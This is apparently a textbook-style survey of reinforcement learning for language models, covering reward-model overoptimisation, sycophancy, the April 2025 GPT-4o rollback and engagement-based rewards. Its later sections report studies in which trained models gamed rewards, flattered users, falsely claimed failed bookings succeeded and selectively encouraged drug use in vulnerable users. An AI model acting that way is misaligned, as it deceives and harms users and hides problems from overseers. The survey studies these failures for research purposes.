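Researchers had long regarded REINFORCE as too noisy for language models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reputation came from experiments with weak starting models. After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a model puts most of its probability on a few words at each position. Its samples are all fairly sensible, so the gradient is less noisy. A critic's errors may then do more harm than the noise it removes.

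They tested this by weakening or removing parts of PPO. Raising λ from 0 to 1, which reduces the critic's influence, steadily improved the reward. PPO's clipping affected fewer than 5% of updates, and turning it off did no harm and may have helped slightly. They also treated the whole reply as one action, since the reward model only scores finished replies.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to a reference text. TL;DR is a summarisation dataset, and HH consists of Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The models had about 7 billion parameters.

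| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four replies | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two replies | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Even REINFORCE with Williams's running average beat PPO on every task. However, the gap was largest on the HH dialogues with the Llama model, where PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four replies. Replies that short suggest that PPO was poorly tuned, and with better tuning it might have come much closer. Ahmadian and colleagues also had no human ratings and did not study what happens when a policy exploits the reward model.

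They also compared RLOO with RAFT, which trains the model to raise the likelihood of only the highest-scoring of several samples. When they added random noise to the rewards, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO. With RAFT, one overrated reply can become the only one the model learns from.

Results outside dialogue are more mixed. In *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), PPO's critic clearly beat simpler baselines on all but one of the classical control tasks tested. The paper attributes the success of critic-free methods in language to strong pre-trained policies and a single reward at the end, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' argument.

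Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that neither PPO nor GRPO is generally better. Their more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, covered control tasks, short mathematics problems and agent tasks in a computer terminal. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic and matched those that relied on it lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

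A critic may therefore be worth training for long conversations, where one score covers many turns, but only if its estimates show which turns helped. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's critics distinguish good responses from bad ones but fail to track how the expected reward changes within a response. Such a critic is a reasonable baseline for the whole reply but helps little with credit assignment.

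### How far to optimise

A reward model only approximates human preferences, so a better algorithm may just exploit its errors faster. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as training continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on a smaller model's scores and used the gold model to measure the "true" reward.

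Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where R is 0 for the original policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks where the derivative is zero:

a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1

At that point R equals b × d. The true reward is back to zero when log d = a/b, which is e times as far from the start, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

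| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Most of the gain comes early, and a policy that trains for long enough ends up worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. In the example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best true reward from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from training because it was better to begin with, but it did not exploit the reward model more.

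Their result on the KL penalty is less encouraging. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same true reward whether or not they were trained with the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

The formula predicts that fresh data would help more. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times during training, the true reward would increase by an extra b × d × log k. In the example, four rounds would add 1.88 at the old peak. This is an extrapolation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

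The gold model also has flaws. Gao and colleagues print answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", each the highest-scoring of n samples. The best of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes as a "structural vulnerability" that damages passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model, which stands in for the true reward, thus scored an elaborate wrong answer above the right one. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, but not the additional gap between the gold model and people.

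Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can grow only about as fast as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that training allows. A larger K lets the policy be more selective, but selection only helps as long as the comparisons show which replies are better. The law fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although these experiments used other ways of optimising than policy gradients. The logarithm makes progress expensive. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 11%.

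### Longer answers

Length is an obvious feature for a policy to exploit. If the longer answer in most comparisons is also the more informative one, a reward model may learn that longer is better. The policy can then write answers much longer than those in the comparison data. Gao and colleagues saw policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

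*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines length in methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which have no separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(q(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every reply to a message, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two scores. DPO can therefore replace q with the policy in training and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the policy in effect serving as its own reward model.

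Gao and colleagues' curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to the reference policy, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies could evidently exploit other features too.

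### Penalties written during training

In a counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues used a method they call Dynalize to test whether developers can deal with such features as they appear. The policy was a Qwen3.5 model with extra supervised training for clinical work, and the reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. Each training step used 32 conversations with 16 replies each, and a reply's advantage was its reward minus the group mean.

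Every five steps, GLM 5.2, the language model that proposed the penalties, read 32 recent replies with their scores. It focused on the replies that scored above their group's average, because those are the ones that training reinforces. It could add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model then checked every new reply against the list:

r = (reward model's score) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

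A penalty left the list when none of the sampled replies triggered it any more.

The external test was MindEval, in which the counsellor talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. With penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 without them, although the reward model's own score was slightly lower (0.92 compared with 1.00). The "late" columns below average the checkpoints between steps 150 and 200:

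| Criterion | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, late | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic language | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

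About half of the decline came from the last criterion, which means much of the gaming was stylistic. By the end of training, the average reply showed more than four of the listed habits without penalties and fewer than two with them. Some replies also had worse faults. When one patient said that he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and that they had eaten ice cream, the counsellor trained without penalties asked what she was like "on that first date", though nobody had mentioned a first date.

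The method can only react to habits that have already appeared. At first, replies opening with "Okay" became more common in both runs. In the run with penalties, they became less common only after a penalty covered them, apparently the one for conversational filler that GLM 5.2 added at step 47.

Habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In a parallel creative-writing run without penalties, the share of private reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

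### Retraining and longer conversations

An alternative is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs of replies from their training run. Both replies in a pair answered the same conversation, but one scored highly and had none of the listed habits, while the other had at least one. They added these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model and restarted policy training. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

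The new policy had mostly different habits. One new penalty was for closing a conversation with a reply as short as "Night.", almost the opposite of the padding that many of the original penalties targeted. The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one, so the usual check would have shown neither an improvement nor the new weakness.

This is a weaker test of retraining than Gao and colleagues have in mind. The new pairs contained no new human judgments, since the old reward model and a language model had effectively chosen the winners. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once and then started over, instead of updating the reward model as the policy changed. In any case, if Aouad and colleagues' law applied here, going from 30,000 to 45,000 comparisons would raise the limit by only about 2%.

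They also trained the policy on longer conversations. In the main experiment, the policy wrote one reply to a recorded conversation, so the reward model could not detect repetition across the policy's replies, such as starting each one with "Okay". In the multi-turn version, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward was the average of the replies' scores. The reward model could now detect the repetition, but the benchmark score still peaked and then declined. GLM 5.2 found some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once, and added penalties for unearned praise, a mild form of sycophancy. Penalties kept the benchmark score high in this version too.

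A reward model trained to compare single replies may not have learned to penalize repetition across turns. Averaging the scores also makes credit assignment harder, because every word in all four replies gets the same advantage.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, tested their own method, and three of them had helped to create MindEval. Outsiders cannot repeat the counselling experiment exactly because its reward model and conversations are private. The creative-writing run is easier to check because it used a public reward model and public prompts. In that run too, the benchmark score fell with the reward model alone, from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, but ended at 60.5 with penalties.

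GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own advice. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations, and both also rated the run with penalties higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but all three judges are language models, and the paper reports no ratings of the trained counsellors by psychologists or patients.

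The method and the test also overlap somewhat. The instructions for finding bad habits mention formulaic openings, templated structure and excessive length, and one of MindEval's five criteria penalises formulaic replies, so an improvement on that criterion is almost guaranteed. On the other four, the late checkpoints trained with penalties beat the best checkpoint trained without them by only 0.03 to 0.19 points. A developer who could recognise that best checkpoint and stop training there would get much of the benefit without writing any penalties.

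Not every penalised habit is clearly a fault. One penalty applies to introducing an observation with words like "tell me if this misses the mark", which some psychologists might defend as tact. The reward model was trained on data from psychologists, but here the judgement of a general language model overrode its score.

### Rubrics and restricted gradients

Rubric rewards replace the preference model with a checklist. A person or a language model writes the checklist for a task or a single prompt, and another language model scores each reply against it. The advantage over a reward model is that developers can read and correct the criteria. But a rubric, like a hand-written formula, can leave out something important, and expert criteria don't guarantee a consistent reward. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies with a shared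 rubric.

Dynalize combines a reward model with penalties. The reward model captures preferences that are hard to put into words, and the penalties act as a negative rubric based on the policy's observed behavior. Designers therefore don't have to predict every way the policy might game the reward, but a person or an automated system still has to detect each one.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a remedy that doesn't require identifying the trick. They first train the model briefly on clean supervised examples and record how its weights change. From each matrix of changes they extract the one, five or ten most important directions. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G of each matrix with

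G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights them by importance. The projection discards any part of the gradient that points elsewhere.

They tested this on mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model and a deliberate loophole in the training task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With five trusted directions, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. Two methods that smooth the updates without fixing their direction delayed the collapse but also ended at zero.

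This is a preliminary workshop paper on one small model, and nobody has shown that the method works for dialogue. Mathematics has clean examples with answers that a program can check. A chatbot's developers could use good recorded replies instead, but the policy could then change only in directions found by imitating those replies. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics, where using fewer directions suppressed the loophole for longer but limited how much the model could learn.

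## Live approval and engagement as the reward

Unlike paid labellers, who compare replies to other people's questions, chatbot users judge replies to their own. They do this for free whenever they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, ask for a different answer or come back the next day. Companies with millions of users can collect far more of these signals than the 2019 experiments with laughter and sentiment could, and some have used them to improve their products. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT four days after the rollout began, because the model had started flattering users.

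### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people a week were using at the time. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and gave more technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The training broadly follows the pattern of a policy-gradient method, though neither account names the algorithm. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

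| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

The new version did more than pay compliments. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

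OpenAI had tested the model in three ways before the release, with mixed results. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good", and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

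The trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well. The summarisation experiments had the same problem when they used ROUGE as both the reward and the test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good. It also started adding tests for flattery to its release process, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. In training, it said it would explicitly steer the model away from flattery and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either account whether the thumbs signal stayed in the reward.

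### What caused the flattery

OpenAI established that the update included the new thumbs signal, that the model became more flattering, and that its tests missed the change. It is less certain about what caused the flattery. Its "early assessment" is that each of the update's changes, though beneficial alone, may have contributed when combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The accounts don't mention retraining the same model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious experiment.

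A made-up example shows that the explanation is at least possible. A user presents a weak business plan, and the reference policy is equally likely to reply frankly or with flattery. The main reward scores the frank reply 0.3 higher. The developer then adds three new signals, each of which takes 15% of the total weight and scores the flattering reply 0.4 higher. The last column uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1:

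| New signals | Weight of the main reward | Frank reply's lead | Share of frank replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.300 | 95% |
| 1 | 85% | 0.195 | 88% |
| 2 | 70% | 0.090 | 71% |
| 3 | 55% | −0.015 | 46% |

A developer who tested each signal separately would see the share of frank replies fall only from 95% to 88%, and might well accept that in return for happier users. But the three signals together make flattery more common than frank replies. The real update was more complicated, since it also involved memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

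### How approval comes to reward agreement

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and gave up correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

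To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dialogues. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which reply has more of the feature, and each α is the weight that people apparently give to it. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward that people can read. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (72%).

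Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of whether a reply would win, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time, the agreeable reply's reward is higher by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user in 20% of its replies. At the optimum with β = 1, that share rises only to 24%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 74%, even though people's preferences are the same. If the user is mistaken, people's preference for truthful replies may offset this effect. But when somebody asks for an opinion on a poem, there is often no fact to check.

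People also can't reward the truth reliably if they don't know it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies that agreed with each one. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred these replies to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred an explained correction to the false reply, but chose the false reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also favoured explained corrections overall, but were less reliable on harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's mistake, so a user who holds the false belief might do worse.

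The effect of reinforcement learning was mixed. During the training of Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's taste and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, which reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. They got even less sycophantic replies by inserting a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, before each conversation that the reward model scored.

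### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the controlled experiment that OpenAI's accounts lack, although their users were simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. The simulated users gave it thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and training continued until approval stopped rising.

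Williams and colleagues used an iterated version of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) rather than REINFORCE or PPO. KTO suits live products because it needs only separate good and bad examples, not pairs of replies to the same message. In each round, the current model talks to users, and KTO makes its highly rated replies more likely and its badly rated ones less likely. The updated model then talks to users in the next round. They expect training with other algorithms to produce the same tricks, since the problem is in the feedback. In early tests, a method that trains only on the best samples gave similar results.

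They built four settings with conversations of one or two turns, and designed the users so that bad behaviour could earn approval:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | to encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | not hearing that the booking had failed | to claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
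| Advice about a risky action | a good experience after taking the risk | to leave out the dangers |
| Politics | agreement | to agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model almost never showed it outside some of the advice conversations. Larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, learned it too.

People in therapy conversations are unlikely to all thank a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users who could be manipulated into approving. The background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even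 when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Simple arithmetic explains why so small a group is enough. Suppose the vulnerable users approve only of encouragement, and everybody else approves only of caution:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everybody | 0.02 |
| Caution everybody | 0.98 |
| Encourage the vulnerable 2%, caution the rest | 1.00 |

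The policy conditions each reply on the user's message, so it can raise its reward in one kind of conversation without losing any in the others. If the vulnerable group is smaller, there are fewer training examples from it, but they still move the policy in the same direction. A developer who compared the last two policies in a user trial would see approval rise by two points and no sign of a problem.

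A model usually has no information about the paid labeller who will score its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labellers share. Users, however, rate conversations in which they have revealed a great deal about themselves, so a model can also exploit weaknesses particular to one user.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the examples, the harmful behaviour hardly declined. But the model scored better on public safety tests, so the remedy mainly hid the problem.

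They then had GPT-4o-mini remove training conversations with harmful replies. They gave it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale, and in one version used the rejected replies as bad examples. The filter often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about a successful booking, but the model learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in such weather. This behaviour is harder for a filter to recognise, and probably for a user too.

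Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even when every simulated user in training was open to manipulation. When only 2% were, the model scored the same as before training. General tests contain few messages like those of the vulnerable users, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations similar to those used in training, which only the developer can do.

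The model's written reasoning didn't help much either. In it, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message, although the researchers had not trained it on such reasoning. They do not treat this reasoning as a record of real intentions, since it may not match the process that produced the reply.

The experiment depends heavily on its simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people probably reward bad advice, and the 2% result means a minority may be enough. This is reasonable, but real ratings are sparse and noisy, and nobody has shown how many a model would need to identify such a group.

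### Chai's trial of engagement

A company can also reward a chatbot for keeping people on its app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes trials at Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, further trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

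A small reward model learned from proxy labels, which a program can take from the chat log without asking anyone for a judgment:

- Continuation: a reply is good if the user goes on writing afterwards.
- Retry: a reply is bad if the user presses the button for a different one.
- Both: a reply is good only if the user continues and doesn't ask for another.

For each message, Chai's chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This did not use policy gradients or change the chatbot's parameters, though the researchers describe it as a first step towards PPO. Choosing the best of four shifts the distribution of replies only slightly, by a KL divergence of at most log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. A policy-gradient run can shift it much further, far enough for over-optimisation to set in.

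Chai assigned new users to one of the reward models or to the same chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. Retention is the share who used the chatbot on day 30. All figures are relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

| Label | Conversation length | Retries | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

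The margin of error for retention is about 4.5 points. The gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 users had stayed without the reward model, about 13 would have stayed with the best one.

Conversation length was a poor guide to retention. The continuation label produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention, while the retry label hardly lengthened chats and produced twice that gain. Irvine and colleagues nevertheless used conversation length to choose which reward models to test for 30 days, so they may have discarded good ones. In 2019, Saleh and colleagues had already found that people talked longest to their worst bot.

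Retention measures whether people come back but not why. A lonely person who gets some comfort from the app and then spends more time with friends counts as a loss, while compulsive use counts as a success. Chai didn't ask whether the people who stayed were happier, slept less or saw fewer friends, so the trial doesn't show whether the higher-scoring replies were good for them. It does show that simply choosing among four replies can change how many people come back.

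OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could reward dependence if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return. A better measure would require asking people later how the advice turned out.

### Eleven chatbots and a warmer tone

Two studies from 2026 measured what retention leaves out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results:

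| Messages | People who affirmed | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 48% more |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% of posts affirmed |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | not given | 47% of statements affirmed |

The zero for Reddit is by design because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned. For the other two sets, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor rejected the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so chatbots are not endorsing nearly everything people ask about.

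In the most realistic of three experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. People who used the agreeable version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings or retention would therefore have favoured the agreeable version.

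The experiment recorded only whether people said they would return. Both versions of the chatbot took a side, so it also doesn't show how users would rate a neutral one. The researchers had trouble building a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

In the Nature study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies with ordinary supervised learning. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad.

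As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than the additional training. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one of the smallest. A developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI did.

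Neither study isolates reinforcement learning as the cause of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested finished products whose training had many stages, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't use a reward. The Nature result suggests another explanation for the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI had adjusted the model's personality in the same update, and a friendlier personality might have made it more agreeable even without thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

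### The case for using approval

Approval is still evidence of whether a reply was useful. OpenAI calls its thumbs signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people preferred truthful replies when other features were equal. Chai users who didn't need to ask for a second answer had probably received a better first one. A developer who ignored these signals would have to rely on paid labellers, who don't know what the user wanted.

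Training a system to avoid replies that people dislike may work better than training it to seek replies they love. About 84% of the ratings on Chai's app were the maximum of four stars, so a top rating conveys little information. Irvine and colleagues found that a reward model trained to recognise replies with at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one trained to recognise four-star replies lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. But avoiding disliked replies wouldn't have helped the booking assistant, whose users gave a thumbs-down when it honestly told them that a booking had failed. A developer can check that complaint against the booking system's records, and should trust those over the rating.

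The evidence that newer models flatter less is weaker. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but that version was older, and the company gave no scores. The developer's choices evidently matter more than the release date. Among the five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was the least affected by a user's wrong suggestion. Llama 2, released several months later, was the most affected, and its accuracy dropped by up to 27%.

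Comparisons over time are also difficult because researchers measure different things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five definitions in use and criticizes studies for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user or reasonably reconsidering.

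*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. The later stages include supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, so removing thumbs-up ratings from the reward would probably not be enough to stop a model from giving in.

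## Simulated users and rewards for whole conversations

A thumbs-up or a reward model's score usually applies to a single reply, but a reply can look good by itself and still lead to a worse result later in the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user, played by another language model, asks for a short program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary language model immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. A model trained on whole conversations first asked what the user wanted, and its final program passed every test. A judge that rated only the first replies for helpfulness preferred the immediate code.

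### When a clarifying question pays off

Suppose the user hasn't mentioned whether to keep the punctuation. A chatbot that writes the code at once guesses right half the time. If it guesses wrong, the user complains, and the chatbot's correction works in 60% of cases, so 80% of conversations end with working code. If the chatbot asks first, 95% do. A judge of single replies might still give the immediate code 0.7 and the question 0.3.

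Training on whole conversations replaces the reward for one reply with a sum over turns:

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T]

Here rₜ is the reward after turn t, T is the number of turns, and γ ≤ 1 discounts later rewards. In the example, only working code earns a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.77 and asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. With γ = 0.7, guessing is worth more, 0.71 against 0.665, because the discount for the extra turn lowers the expected reward by more than the better code raises it.

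The average in J covers the user's messages as well as the chatbot's. The probability of a conversation is a product of the chatbot's probabilities and the user's, but the user's don't depend on the chatbot's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient:

∇J = E[(R − b) × (∇log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log p(a_T | s_T))]

R is the discounted total reward, b is the baseline, aₜ is the chatbot's reply at turn t, and sₜ is the conversation before that reply. REINFORCE therefore needs no formula for the user's behaviour, but every sampled reply still needs an answer. Developers usually generate these answers with a user simulator, a model that writes the user's side of the conversation. In the self-play experiments of 2016, the simulator was a second copy of the chatbot.

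### Sharing out the final reward

The formula above gives every turn the same credit, as in Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn counselling run. A developer can also have a judge score each turn, or estimate each reply's future value by simulating several continuations and averaging their final rewards.

If the chatbot guesses and asks equally often, and γ is 1, the average final reward is 0.875. The table compares a conversation in which the chatbot guessed wrong and then fixed the program with one in which it asked first. Both conversations end with working code.

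| Method | Credit for the wrong guess | Credit for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every turn | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Judge's score for each turn | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Estimated future value | −0.075 | 0.075 |

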